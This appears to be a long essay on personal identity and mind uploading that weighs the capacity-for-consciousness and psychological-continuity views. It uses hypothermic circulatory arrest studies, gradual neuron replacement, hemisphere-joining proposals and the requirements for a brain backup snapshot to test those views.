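Uzgalis quotes a passage in which Dainton says that a person survives if "the range of potential experiences available to one remains the same", and objects that many people have much the same range. A replica would have it too, so Dainton's argument against psychological theories would also count against Dainton's own theory. The objection is strong if the range is all that matters. Dainton can reply that a replica's capacities couldn't contribute to the original's stream of consciousness because they are in a separate head. But Dainton then has to explain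 why the capacities in a brain on Tuesday morning could have contributed to the stream that stopped there on Monday night. The obvious explanation is that the earlier state of the brain caused the later one, but according to Uzgalis, Dainton rules out using causal connections to bridge gaps.

On Duncan's more exact account, someone has the capacity for consciousness at a given time if their parts are arranged so that they are conscious, or would be if appropriately stimulated. Appropriate stimulation can't add or remove any of the parts directly responsible for consciousness, or rearrange them except in the small ways that any stimulation would. Alarm clocks, cold water and CPR count, but transplanting part of the brain responsible for consciousness doesn't.

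Duncan then suggests a test for whether two people at neighbouring times have the same capacity. They do if what remains after removing every part they don't share could still be conscious. If their brains differ by one neuron, what remains could be conscious. If one entire cerebrum (the large upper part of the brain) has replaced another, nothing relevant remains, so the capacity is new. A person survives over longer periods through an unbroken chain of such connections, so someone can have the same capacity as the eight-year-old they once were.

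On this account, the length of a transfer gap makes no difference. A person could survive a century without experience if the parts of their brain stayed in working order, but they would not survive as a copy made of new parts, even if the copy started at the instant the original stopped.

On Duncan's account, a person whose capacity disappears for a while and then returns can't be the same person, because the chain of connections is broken. For readers who find that hard to accept, Duncan suggests allowing connections across a gap if the later capacity depends causally on the earlier one, shares enough parts with it, or both. If causal dependence were enough, a copy could qualify, because it gets its structure from the original brain. The account rules out copies because it requires shared parts, which Duncan presents as one plausible requirement but doesn't claim to have proved.

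### How much of a capacity is enough?

The capacity answer has two weaknesses. The first is that an unused capacity reassures people less than continuing experience does. Suppose surgeons anaesthetise Ann, remove the tissue that makes her conscious, and put it into Ben's head in place of his own. The person who wakes up remembers Ben's childhood and wants to go home to Ben's wife. If having the same capacity for consciousness makes someone the same person, this is Ann. Some people would accept that if Ann had stayed awake and felt one set of memories give way to another, but fewer would accept it when she was unconscious. Yet it would be strange if Ann's survival depended on an ordinary anaesthetic. So she survives in both cases or in neither, and it isn't obvious which intuition we should give up.

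The other weakness is that brains can temporarily lose the capacity for consciousness. Suppose an injury damages the tissue that supports Ann's consciousness, and for a week nothing could wake her. Then the tissue heals and she wakes up with her memories intact. On Duncan's strict account, Ann died and a new person woke up. Duncan accepts this result, but her family and most doctors wouldn't.

Dainton and Bayne have suggested that Ann could also survive if her brain would regain the capacity without help. But then, if a surgeon had to relieve the swelling, the patient who woke up would be someone else, even though Ann would have survived if it had gone down by itself. Dainton has also considered a looser rule, on which people survive as long as fairly minor repairs would restore the capacity. Ann would then survive the surgery, but repairs range from easing a swelling to rebuilding the whole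 cerebrum from a recording, and there is no natural point at which they stop being minor.

Loosening the rule to cover comas also makes the first weakness worse. If an unused capacity for experience is less reassuring than a stream of experience, a broken capacity is less reassuring still. The loosened rule therefore no longer gives us a good reason to think that a capacity is what keeps a person going.

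Suppose a machine took Ann's cerebrum apart while she was unconscious and put every particle back exactly where it had been. Some people would say she had survived. If they are right, it's hard to see why she wouldn't also survive as a copy made from different particles of the same kinds. The brain replaces most of its matter within a few months anyway, but it does so gradually, and defenders of the capacity answer can argue that this difference is decisive.

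### Does a person go where the memories go?

The best-known case for psychological continuity is Derek Parfit's teletransporter, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body while destroying it. A radio signal takes the information to Mars in about three minutes, during which the traveller's brain doesn't exist anywhere. A machine on Mars then builds a replica out of new matter. The person on Mars wakes up about an hour after the traveller lost consciousness on Earth, and remembers pressing the button.

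Parfit then supposes that a new scanner leaves the original body alive. There are now two people who remember pressing the button. They can't both be identical to the traveller, because they aren't identical to each other. Parfit therefore held that psychological continuity amounts to identity only when it doesn't branch. But it seems odd that the success of a trip should depend on whether a machine on another planet destroyed the original body. Parfit concluded that what matters is the psychological relation rather than identity, and the person on Mars has that relation to the traveller whether or not the original body survives.

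Wiley still speaks of identity but allows it to branch. On Wiley's view, a person's identity rests on their present experience of their memories, so it connects them only to the past. It makes sense to ask which past person someone was, and two people could have the same answer, but Wiley thinks it makes no sense to ask which future person someone will become. A traveller's last thought before the scan leads to one next thought in the original body and another in the copy. Both follow it equally smoothly, so neither person has a better claim to be the one who had it. Wiley compares the mind to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which exists in thousands of recordings but is still one symphony.

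If the original stays awake, it isn't clear what would count as a transfer gap, because the copy's first experience comes before the original's last. The copy's memories continue from the moment of the scan, and whatever happens to the original afterwards isn't part of the copy's past. This isn't a problem on Wiley's view, but it is a serious one if a single stream has to pass from the brain to the copy, because the stream is still in the brain.

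To argue that an unbroken stream doesn't matter, Wiley imagines two patients, Alice and Bob, who recover after nearly freezing. Suppose that cooling below 12 °C destroys the original person and a new one wakes up. According to their records, Alice fell below that temperature and Bob didn't, so everyone, including Alice, thinks of her as a copy. Decades later, someone discovers that both measurements were wrong, which means that Alice was the original and Bob was the copy, and nobody had noticed. Wiley concludes that we can do without a kind of identity that has no effect on anything.

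That doesn't follow. If someone secretly swapped a painting for a perfect forgery, visitors would notice nothing, but the original would still be gone. The example shows that Alice and Bob can't tell by introspection whether they are copies, but not that there is no fact about whether they are.

Wiley makes a similar argument about memory. We can't rule out that the world began a few seconds ago, with all of us already remembering a long past, because memories are the only evidence we have. Wiley takes this as a reason to think that identity consists in the experience of one's memories. But it could equally be a reason to think that memories are fallible evidence of identity. Someone with false memories of commanding the French army at Waterloo isn't Napoleon. Uzgalis points out that we can't separate real memories from false ones without asking what caused them. A copy's memories would pass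 that test, because they come from the original's life through the scan, but the need for the test means that memory alone isn't enough for identity.

The advice to look only backwards is also hard to follow when it matters. Someone deciding whether to undergo a scan wants to know what will happen to them. Wiley answers that someone will wake up remembering the decision as their own, and that survival never amounts to more than this. If the scan leaves the original alive, the original will also remember the decision and feel that nothing happened. Wiley regards that as a practical problem, which people can avoid by choosing a destructive scan. To someone who isn't already convinced, that sounds like killing the original to prevent their disappointment.

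### Brains that stop and start again

Wiley also argues from real medical cases. Surgeons sometimes have to stop a patient's circulation to operate on the aorta, the main artery from the heart. They first cool the body so that the brain needs less oxygen, a technique called hypothermic circulatory arrest. A few people have also revived after drowning in icy water, including one whose temperature had fallen below 14 °C. Wiley says that neurons stop working below about 21 °C, that none of that person's neurons fired for an hour, and that nobody thinks a different person woke up.

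In clinical recordings, the temperature at which the EEG goes silent varies considerably between patients. Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, recorded the EEG of 109 patients as surgeons cooled them. On average, the signal began to break up into bursts separated by silence at 24.4 °C and went silent at 17.8 °C. Only 60% of patients had a silent EEG by the time they had reached 18 °C or spent 30 minutes cooling, and silence was certain only below 12.5 °C or after more than 50 minutes. *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals* gives a range from 7.2 °C to 23.1 °C. The claim about a full hour is probably too strong as well, since a body in icy water starts at 37 °C and takes time to cool.

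A silent EEG also doesn't prove that every neuron has stopped firing. *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* (McDevitt, Gul and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 studies with 3,287 patients and found that researchers often define silence as less than 2 microvolts for two or three minutes. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined signals of many neurons, so they could miss scattered firing or activity deep in the brain. But a silent EEG does mean that the waking brain's large-scale activity has stopped, including any alpha rhythm that might have divided experience into frames.

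When surgeons warm the patient, the brain recovers in stages rather than resuming where it left off. Stecker and colleagues found that its responses to stimulated nerves returned first, then bursts of activity, then a continuous EEG. The risk of neurological problems afterwards rose by a factor of 1.56 for each degree warmer that patients had to be before their EEG became continuous. The patients were also under anaesthetic, so their last experience came well before the silence and their next one well after it. These operations are therefore unlike stopping a brain between two frames and starting it again at the next.

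Most patients seem to keep their memories and abilities after circulatory arrest. In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues interviewed 29 patients, and people who knew them, about the patients' work and daily lives, and reported that cognitive abilities were fully preserved. CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* summarises a comparison of 29 patients who had circulatory arrest with 33 whose heart surgery didn't require it. Afterwards, 11 patients in the first group and 13 in the second had cognitive problems, including some memory loss, and these were no more common after longer arrests. This suggests that the surgery caused most of the problems, rather than the arrest.

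The procedure isn't harmless, though. McDevitt and colleagues found rates of neurological problems between 0 and 21%, with symptoms ranging from confusion to paralysis. The American College of Cardiology's *Cognitive Effects During Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* (2023) describes a randomised trial in which patients had less grey matter and weaker connections between brain regions after surgery, whatever temperature the surgeons had used. The surgeons kept some blood flowing to the brain, so the trial is a poor model of a complete stop.

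*Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2025), a feasibility trial, was the first study of whether patients are conscious during circulatory arrest. A tablet computer presented sights and sounds to 36 patients at ten hospitals during surgery. A brain with a silent EEG probably has no experience, but researchers have inferred this from the EEG and haven't tested it much.

These operations are good evidence that memory and character don't depend on continuous electrical activity. Whatever stores them must survive cooling, and the connections between neurons are the obvious candidate. If we also accept that the patients survive as the same people, survival can't require uninterrupted brain activity. That removes one common objection to scan-and-copy, that it stops brain activity.

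Recovery after the brain is cooled doesn't show that a person could survive in a copy. A cooled brain keeps its own cells in place, and their chemistry continues slowly. Warming it adds no parts and rearranges very little, so warming should count as appropriate stimulation in Duncan's sense, and the patient would have the capacity for consciousness throughout. Psychological theories also imply that the patient survives, since the memories do, so these cases can't decide between the two approaches. The fact that everyone treats the patients as the same people isn't strong evidence that they are, because everyone would treat an undetected duplicate the same way.

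### Where the temporal grain would matter

On psychological theories, including Parfit's and Wiley's, a copy needs the right memories and character, with the right kind of cause, for the person to survive. It makes no difference whether the original's experience came in 100 ms frames or had no smallest unit, or how long the copy waits to start. Losing the last few minutes of memory might matter, but it would matter equally whether or not those minutes came in frames.

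Whether experience comes in discrete moments is also irrelevant on Duncan's theory, but for the opposite reason. On that theory, the person doesn't survive as the copy because the copy is made of new parts.

Whether experience is discrete matters more to Dainton. If it comes in frames, he would have to say that frames can be co-conscious without overlapping, or give up co-consciousness as the basis of survival. The first option would leave it unclear why a copy's first frame couldn't be co-conscious with the original's last.

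Whether experience comes in discrete moments matters most if survival requires experience without any pause. On that view, if there are gaps between moments, nobody survives for even a second. If there are no gaps, a transfer timed perfectly to the boundary between two moments would leave no pause. But one moment directly following another isn't enough to make a single stream, since at any instant one person's percept is ending just as a stranger's begins. The moments also need a causal connection or a shared brain. If they need a shared brain, no copy qualifies, even with perfect timing. If a causal connection is enough, a copy has one with or without a pause, so timing would matter only if survival also required no pause, which would mean that nobody survives a dreamless sleep.

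## Would replacing the brain gradually avoid any gap?

Someone who thinks a pause in experience would be fatal could replace the brain's parts while it keeps working, instead of scanning and copying it. Two proposals describe how a person might stay conscious through this. One replaces neurons one at a time, and the other joins an artificial half-brain to a living half.

### One neuron at a time

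In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) gives the standard account of neuron-by-neuron replacement. Tiny robots enter the brain, and each attaches to a single neuron. The robot learns how the neuron responds to its inputs and which other neurons it connects to. Once it can imitate the neuron well enough, it takes over, perhaps sending the processing by radio to a computer outside the head. It then moves on to another neuron, until the robots have replaced them all.

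If each device sends the same signals at the same times as the neuron it replaced, the rest of the brain will carry on as before, and so will the person's behaviour. Chalmers argues that their experience would carry on too, because otherwise it would have to either vanish suddenly or fade. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron in 86 billion could make experience vanish. If it faded, someone could see in black and white while sincerely insisting that they still saw colours, which would put them extraordinarily out of touch with their own experience. IIT implies that something like this could happen if the replacements ran on an ordinary computer.

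Assuming that experience does continue during the replacement, Chalmers imagines a man, Dave, who has 1% of his brain replaced every month for 100 months. It is hard to pick the month in which Dave dies. If each step replaces only one neuron, anyone who thinks he dies at a particular step has to accept that losing a single neuron can kill a person, although neurons die in all of us. Chalmers strengthens the argument by keeping Dave awake. Replacing a few neurons doesn't break his experience from one moment to the next, so he has a single stream of experience throughout, which must belong to one person.

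This argument works only if each step is small compared with the whole brain. Chalmers imagines speeding up the replacement from years to hours, minutes and then seconds, and accepts that at some speed so much of the brain changes between moments that the case for continuity becomes "less secure". At the limit, the whole brain changes at once. Chalmers leans towards thinking Dave would survive even that, but considers gradual replacement the safest method.

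### Small jumps and large ones

Wiley and Koene reply that even the slowest replacement is a series of jumps. A device can't occupy the same place as a neuron, so when it takes over, the neuron's role moves 10 to 100 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) without passing through the space between. Across the brain's 86 billion neurons, the jumps add up to between 860 and 8,600 km. If these jumps are harmless, it's unclear why a jump of a few metres, from a brain to a copy across the room, should be fatal.

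Wiley and Koene then imagine a device waiting beside every neuron and a master switch that makes all the devices take over at once. This differs from scan-and-copy only in how far the neurons' roles move, and from gradual replacement only in speed. They find no distance or speed at which survival would turn into death. They also reject the idea that survival could vary smoothly with speed. On that view, replacement at a medium speed might produce someone who was 30% the original person and 70% somebody new, even though the finished brain would be the same, atom for atom, at any speed. They conclude that a person who would survive one of the three methods would survive all of them.

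The argument about distance is convincing, but the argument about speed is weaker, because two identical results can have different histories. A choir can replace its singers one by one without interrupting a song, since each newcomer joins people who are already singing. A new choir that starts at the same bar in another hall gives a different performance, however similar it sounds. Chalmers suggests that opponents of instant replacement could similarly argue that the intermediate stages of gradual brain replacement pass the person's identity along.

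Wiley and Koene answer that nobody has a theory of why the process should matter when the product is the same. Khadangi (2026) proposes one in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, in which a conscious subject must be a single physical process that continues and inherits the consequences of its own earlier responses. Khadangi tested part of this on language models. A copied state behaved exactly like the original, and a state rebuilt in a new process kept its information, but the experiment defined continuity so that the new process counted as a break. On this theory, a gradually altered brain could remain the same subject, but a scanned copy could not. However, Khadangi presents the link to experience as a conjecture, and the break didn't show in the models' behaviour, as Wiley and Koene would expect.

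### Ten seconds, asleep or awake

Three imaginary cases show how much our judgements depend on whether the person is conscious. In each, surgeons replace the neurons that directly produce a person's experience with perfect living copies, so the cases don't depend on whether a machine could be conscious.

Suppose a patient is under general anaesthetic, and surgeons replace these neurons with copies one at a time over 10 seconds. The patient wakes a couple of hours later. Now suppose the surgeons instead remove and destroy all the neurons at once and put in the copies 10 seconds later. Finally, suppose the patient is awake, eyes closed, enjoying a piece of chocolate while the surgeons replace the neurons one at a time over 10 seconds, and the taste never changes.

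If survival depends on phenomenal continuity or the capacity for it, the patient whose neurons the surgeons destroyed all at once has died. The anaesthetised patient whose neurons were replaced one at a time seems hardly better off. Some of the new neurons were connected to old ones for a few seconds, but there was no experience for them to continue. In the chocolate case, though, it is very tempting to think the person survives. The same thing could be happening to you now, and it's hard to believe you would be gone in ten seconds.

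These judgements conflict because the person eating chocolate and the patient whose neurons change one at a time undergo the same physical replacement. If only one of them survives, falling asleep halfway through the replacement would be fatal.

| What the surgeons do | Dainton and Duncan | McMahan | Parfit and Wiley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace neurons one at a time, patient unconscious | survives | dies | survives |
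| Destroy all the neurons, then put in copies | dies | dies | survives |
| Replace neurons one at a time, person awake | survives | dies | survives |

Dainton and Duncan set no limit on how fast neurons can be replaced. Replacing them one at a time passes Duncan's test for keeping the same capacity for consciousness, however quickly the replacements follow one another. The philosopher Jeff McMahan also bases survival on consciousness but allows complete replacement only if it happens much more slowly. McMahan's view is easier to accept for the anaesthetised patient, while Dainton's and Duncan's views are easier to accept for the person eating chocolate. Psychological theories avoid the conflict, since memory and character survive in every case, but they have trouble with dementia.

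### How gradual is gradual if experience comes in moments?

If experience comes in discrete moments, Chalmers's phrase that consciousness continues "from moment to moment" could have an exact meaning. The length of a moment could also set the speed limit that Wiley and Koene ask for. Replacement would be gradual for experience if it were spread over many moments, and sudden if it began and ended within one.

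Wiley and Koene calculate that replacing a whole brain in 100 days would require replacing 10,000 neurons a second, and doing it in 24 hours would require replacing a million a second. At either rate, the number replaced during each moment of experience depends on how long the moment lasts.

| Time to replace the brain | Neurons replaced per 100 ms moment | Neurons replaced per 400 ms moment |
|---|---|---|
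| 100 days | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 24 hours | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 10 seconds | 860 million (1%) | 3.4 billion (4%) |
| 200 ms | 43 billion (50%) | all 86 billion, if the timing is right |

If the replacement took 24 hours, the brains producing neighbouring moments would differ by at most about one neuron in 200,000. If it took 10 seconds and each moment lasted 100 ms, the person would lose 1% of their neurons in each moment, the same share that Dave loses in a month.

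A complete replacement lasting 200 ms can't fit into a 100 ms moment, so a mixture of old and new neurons would produce at least one moment. If moments last 400 ms and the replacement starts at a random time, it has a 50% chance of falling entirely within one moment (1 − 200/400). An 80 ms replacement would have a 20% chance if moments last 100 ms and an 80% chance if they last 400 ms. The same replacement could therefore be gradual for experience if moments are short and sudden if they are long.

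A replacement that fits within one moment of experience, say 100 ms, could still be gradual compared with the brain processing that underlies the experience. Signals take about 10 ms to cross between the hemispheres, so in 100 ms they could cross about ten times, and old neurons could pass their results directly to new ones. If the whole replacement took 1 ms, the old half of the brain would have no time to influence the new half.

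If experience comes in discrete moments, a very fast replacement might be safer in the middle of a moment than at the boundary between two. One experience would then begin in the old brain and end in the new one, and it's hard to see how one experience could belong to two people. Some people might prefer the boundary because no moment would be cut in half, but then no single experience would involve both the old neurons and the new ones. Longer moments would make the middle easier to hit. The argument for the middle assumes that the moment survives the replacement, though. Someone who thinks the original person dies can say that the replacement cut one moment short and started another just like it.

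If experience had a smallest unit, "from moment to moment" would have a definite length, but that wouldn't explain why survival should depend on it. It would be odd if a person could survive a replacement lasting 110 ms but not one lasting 90 ms. If each sense has its own frames, or experience has no smallest unit, there is no single length for survival to depend on.

### Joining an artificial half to a living one

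Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a patient's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and Wiley and Koene point out that everyone regards these patients as having survived. If one half can support consciousness alone, a person might survive having their brain replaced one half at a time. Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, has proposed a similar procedure.

Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* describes a plan in which engineers would work out the wiring of a human brain from electron-microscope images of thin slices, build an artificial network with the same connections, and train it on a lifetime's worth of video. Surgeons would then cut the three bundles of fibres that link the two cerebral hemispheres and insert a chip with electrodes on both sides. Living tissue on the chip would encourage the cut fibres to grow onto it. Each living hemisphere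 would then work with an artificial version of the other.

The artificial halves would begin without any particular person's memories. As the person remembered things, naturally or because electrodes stimulated the brain, the artificial halves would recall them at the same time and store them. When the living halves died, experience would continue in the artificial halves, and engineers would later join these together. Watanabe relies on evidence that cutting the fibres between the hemispheres leaves patients with two independent streams of consciousness. Both streams continue from the original one, and cutting the fibres doesn't kill anyone.

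The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* objects that the procedure would produce too many minds. The operation would leave two, each with one living half and one artificial half. Joining the artificial halves to each other would make three, since each living half would then be on its own. They can't all be identical to the original person, as in Parfit's case of the scanner that leaves the original alive. The post compares this with an embryo that splits into identical twins, and answers "yes, and also no" to whether the original survives. What matters to the person might still continue, as Parfit thought, but the living halves would die, and each would have its own stream of experience until then.

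Watanabe also wants to use the method to test whether machines can be conscious. According to the abstract of a talk, OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), researchers would replace one hemisphere and ask the person whether the left and right sides of their view still looked like a unified whole. If so, they could conclude that the artificial half was conscious. This assumes that each half of the brain normally produces the experience of one side of the view. But in *Dynamics of visual object coding within and across the hemispheres*, Robinson, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) found that a computer program could identify pictures shown on one side of a screen from EEG activity over either hemisphere, though less accurately over the hemisphere on the same side as the picture. The living half might therefore produce a unified view by itself, using information from an artificial half that experienced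 nothing.

In 2022, Watanabe estimated that the hardware might be ready in about a decade, but thought it would be harder to make the network behave like a real brain. The recent work in the University of Tokyo's *研究業績* ("research achievements") includes models of the fruit fly's visual system, which is far simpler than a human hemisphere.

### Keeping up with the living half

In both methods, the artificial part has to work at the speed of the living part. Innocenti (2017), in *Network causality, axonal computations, and Poffenberger*, gives a formula for how fast a nerve fibre carries signals:

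V = (5.5/g) × d

V is the speed in metres per second, d is the fibre's inner diameter in microns, and g is the ratio of its inner to its outer diameter, about 0.7. A fibre with an inner diameter of 1 micron carries signals at about 8 metres per second, so they take about 13 ms to travel 10 cm. Signals in a fibre twice as wide take half as long.

Innocenti reports calculated delays between the hemispheres of 10 ms for prefrontal and motor areas, 12 to 13 ms for parietal areas, and more for visual areas. Reaction times suggest shorter delays. People take only 3 to 5 ms longer to respond to a flash with the hand on the opposite side than with the hand on the same side, perhaps because the fastest fibres are enough to trigger the response. Robinson and colleagues found that information about a picture on the left appeared over the right hemisphere after 78 ms and over the left hemisphere after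 96 ms, a delay of 18 ms. For a picture on the right, it appeared over the left hemisphere after 79 ms and over the right hemisphere after 91 ms, a delay of 12 ms.

A chip between the hemispheres would have to record the signals, pass them to the artificial half and deliver the replies within about the same time. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* notes that fibres linking the same two regions can differ considerably in speed, so the artificial half would have to reproduce a range of delays. Those delays would also need tuning to each person. In *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities*, crossing times in rats varied by about a quarter of a millisecond within one animal, but by several milliseconds between animals.

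The brain already copes with a lag of 12 to 18 ms between its halves, and integration windows are longer than that, so a few extra milliseconds might do no harm. Robinson and colleagues didn't add any delay, so their results don't show how much more the brain could tolerate. Small delays can also add up. If the chip added 5 ms to each crossing and the two halves needed five round trips to settle on a percept, the ten crossings would add 50 ms, which is half of a 100 ms moment and an eighth of a 400 ms one.

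The problem would be harder if Chalmers's robots sent their processing to a computer elsewhere. Radio signals travel 300 km in a millisecond, so a computer 1,500 km away would add at least 10 ms to every exchange between an artificial neuron and a living one. Neighbouring neurons normally exchange signals over a fraction of a millimetre, and there would be billions of such exchanges in the brain.

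This limit applies only while part of the brain is still alive. A finished artificial brain could run at any speed, and a scanned copy never has to keep pace with living tissue. Gradual replacement avoids a pause, but the artificial part has to keep pace with the living part. If it fell too far behind for the two parts to combine their signals, the person might have two streams of experience at once, as split-brain patients seem to.

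## What would a backup have to record, and how often?

A scanned copy never has to keep pace with a living brain, but it does have to start from a record of one. Starting a copy that carries on from where the brain stopped is a different task from reproducing what the brain did over some period. Basing the detail of the record on how many percepts someone has per second, such as taking ten snapshots a second for someone who has ten percepts a second, confuses the two tasks.

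### Recording and restarting

Anyone who wants to reproduce a changing signal has to measure it often enough. The sampling theorem gives the minimum:

measurements per second > 2 × highest frequency in the signal

Ten snapshots a second can therefore reproduce only changes slower than 5 Hz. They would miss the alpha rhythm and record a false, slower wave instead. An 11 Hz rhythm goes through 1.1 cycles between two snapshots, which looks the same as 0.1 of a cycle, so the record would show a 1 Hz wave. Wagon wheels in films can appear to turn backwards for the same reason.

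Neurons communicate by spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond, so ten snapshots a second would catch only about 1% of them. To follow signals with frequencies up to 1,000 Hz, a device would have to measure every neuron more than 2,000 times a second. For 86 billion neurons, at one byte per measurement, that comes to about 170 terabytes a second, or 15 billion gigabytes a day.

Nobody can record even a small brain like this. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods. Calcium imaging, in which active neurons light up under a microscope, can cover about a million neurons in a mouse, but it usually takes between 1 and 30 images a second and misses individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but only from a few thousand neurons at once.

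Even a perfect recording wouldn't be a working copy. Kanai and Ma argue that a machine carries out a computation only if its states change in the right way across a range of inputs, not just in the one run that was recorded. A film of a chess game shows every move, but it can't respond to a new one. *Mind uploading and continuity* (2025), a blog post by SelfAwarePatterns, points out that if the recorded signals were played into a second mind, it would need as long to go through the experience as the first did. It would also feel the effects of actions it had never decided to take.

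Restarting a system is different. Its behaviour over the next short step depends on its present state and on what reaches it from outside:

x(t + Δt) = F(x(t), u(t))

Here x is the complete state, u is the input and F is the rule by which the system changes. Given x at one instant and the inputs that follow, F determines every later state. Earlier states add nothing, because anything in the past that still matters is already reflected in the present state. Similarly, a chess player can take over someone else's game from the position on the board and a few extra facts, such as whose turn it is. The equation doesn't include the length of a conscious moment, so one snapshot of the state is enough whether moments last 30 ms or 400 ms, or experience has no smallest unit.

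The snapshot has to be complete, though. A photograph of a pendulum at its lowest point doesn't show which way it is swinging, so a complete snapshot would also have to record its speed and direction. For a brain, the state probably includes the voltage across each neuron's membrane, the chemicals in each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another), the strength of each synapse, and the spikes still travelling along nerve fibres. Zanichelli and colleagues list other possibilities, such as hormones and the glial cells that surround neurons, and say that only experiments can settle which of them matter.

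A copy wouldn't have to match the original's activity for long. Small errors in a simulated brain can grow until its activity no longer resembles the original's. In their 2008 plan for emulating whole brains, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom therefore proposed ignoring any error smaller than the brain's own random variation.

### Why discrete experience doesn't allow a coarser snapshot

If percepts changed only once every 400 ms, a backup might seem able to leave out whatever the brain does between changes, since the person's experience would stay the same during that time.

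On the two-stage model, unconscious processing continues between percepts and determines the next one. A digital watch works similarly. If it stops while displaying 12:04, a technician who knows only the display can restart it at the beginning of that minute, but it may then be up to a minute off. To restart it correctly, the technician also needs the watch's internal count. Because the display changes so rarely, it doesn't show most of what determines its next change.

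The experiments with streams of lines, in which opposite offsets merge unconsciously, provide an example. Suppose a line offset to the left appears at the start of a stream and a line offset to the right appears 160 ms later. In the researchers' model, the left offset adds 0.019 to the evidence and the right offset subtracts 0.019, and the person's answer depends on the sum when the window closes. Suppose also that technicians stop the brain at 100 ms, after the left offset but before the right one, and start a copy that sees the rest of the stream.

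| | Evidence for left | Evidence for right | Sum | Answers "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never stopped | +0.019 | −0.019 | 0 | 50% |
| Copy from a complete snapshot | +0.019 | −0.019 | 0 | 50% |
| Copy that lost the unfinished processing | 0 | −0.019 | −0.019 | about 75% |

The copy that lost the unfinished processing would tend to report a rightward offset that the original wouldn't have reported. If its visual system opened a new window when it started, that window would also close late, at about 550 ms instead of 450 ms. An offset at 490 ms, which the original could have reported separately, would then merge with the earlier one.

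This is only an illustration, since nobody has copied a person partway through a display.

Stopping the brain just as a percept appears wouldn't avoid the problem, because processing for the next one has already begun. If each object has its own window, something will be half-finished at almost any instant. The EEG study by Menétrey and colleagues suggests that the snapshot would have to capture activity at close to a single instant. A program trained to detect an offset from brain activity at one instant worked well only close to that instant. The activity that carries the information keeps changing, so an average over the whole window would not preserve it.

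Still, losing this processing would cause only one or two wrong percepts. Patients whose brains stop all electrical activity during circulatory arrest lose all their unfinished percepts, and people don't generally think this changes who they are. A copy made from a coarse snapshot wouldn't carry on exactly where the original stopped, but doing so is a much stricter standard than keeping someone's memories and character.

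### Reading a brain that keeps changing

A state snapshot describes one instant, and no scanner could read a whole brain in an instant. If a scanner reads different parts at different times, its record combines states that never existed together, an error called scan skew.

Auditors face the same problem when they count the cash at two branches of a bank. Suppose they visit the north branch at noon and the south branch at one o'clock, and a van carries £1,000 from north to south at half past twelve. They will count that £1,000 twice. If the van goes the other way, they won't count it at all. A brain scan could make the same error with a spike that crosses between the hemispheres in 10 ms. If the scanner reads the left hemisphere just before the spike leaves it and the right just after the spike arrives, the copy's right hemisphere will receive the same signal a second time.

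To record every neuron within 1 ms of the others, a scanner would have to read 86 trillion neurons a second. If the scan took one second, the copy might begin by seeing a ball in the air while hearing it land. Connections change more slowly, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that synapses can change within minutes, so a scan lasting a day would also mix earlier and later states of some of the wiring.

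Fixing the tissue avoids this problem. Before slicing the brain for scan-and-copy, technicians pump in chemicals that lock its structure in place. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a plan that would take about a year to image a whole human brain. Because fixed tissue doesn't change, the last slice imaged would show the brain in the same state as the first, imaged a year earlier.

Fixing removes the skew partly by destroying the fastest-changing part of the state. It stops the brain's activity and lets its electrical and chemical gradients run down, so a later scan can't show which neurons were about to fire. The fixing chemicals also travel through the blood vessels and reach some cells before others. The delay probably matters little for recording connections, but it would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to stop every part of a brain between the same two frames.

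Fixing also kills the person, so it can produce only one backup. Regular backups would need a way to read a living brain. Chalmers suggests that the robots from gradual replacement, or brain imaging far finer than any that exists, might do this. If every neuron had its own robot, the robots could all store their neurons' states at an agreed time, and the skew would be no larger than the errors in their clocks.

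Backups would be much easier once a mind ran on a computer, because the computer could pause between two steps and save every part as it was at the same moment. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse neuron takes up 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that size, 86 billion neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, far less than the images from a brain scan would.

### Is stable structure enough?

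If fixing a brain destroys its activity, it matters whether a copy could do without that activity. Two findings suggest that it could. Long-term memories survive circulatory arrest, and drugs that block the making of new proteins disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during or soon after learning, but not if it receives them six or more days later. Something fairly stable therefore holds old memories, though researchers disagree about what. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reports that most studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence is still missing.

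Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, not molecular details. But only 46% agreed that scientists could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, down to its individual molecules, and 32% disagreed. When asked what else such a reading might require, 47% named measurements of changing brain activity, the most common answer.

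The researchers also asked about brains preserved with fixative and then cooled for storage. The median estimate of the probability that such a brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, with few close to 50%.

Respondents gave a median probability of 40% that an emulation made from a preserved brain could reproduce the original's long-term memories if researchers knew only how the species' neurons generally behave. The median rose to 62% if researchers also had recordings of that individual's brain cells. *How likely is brain preservation to work*, an essay on the results, concludes that the main objection to preservation is that structure alone isn't enough.

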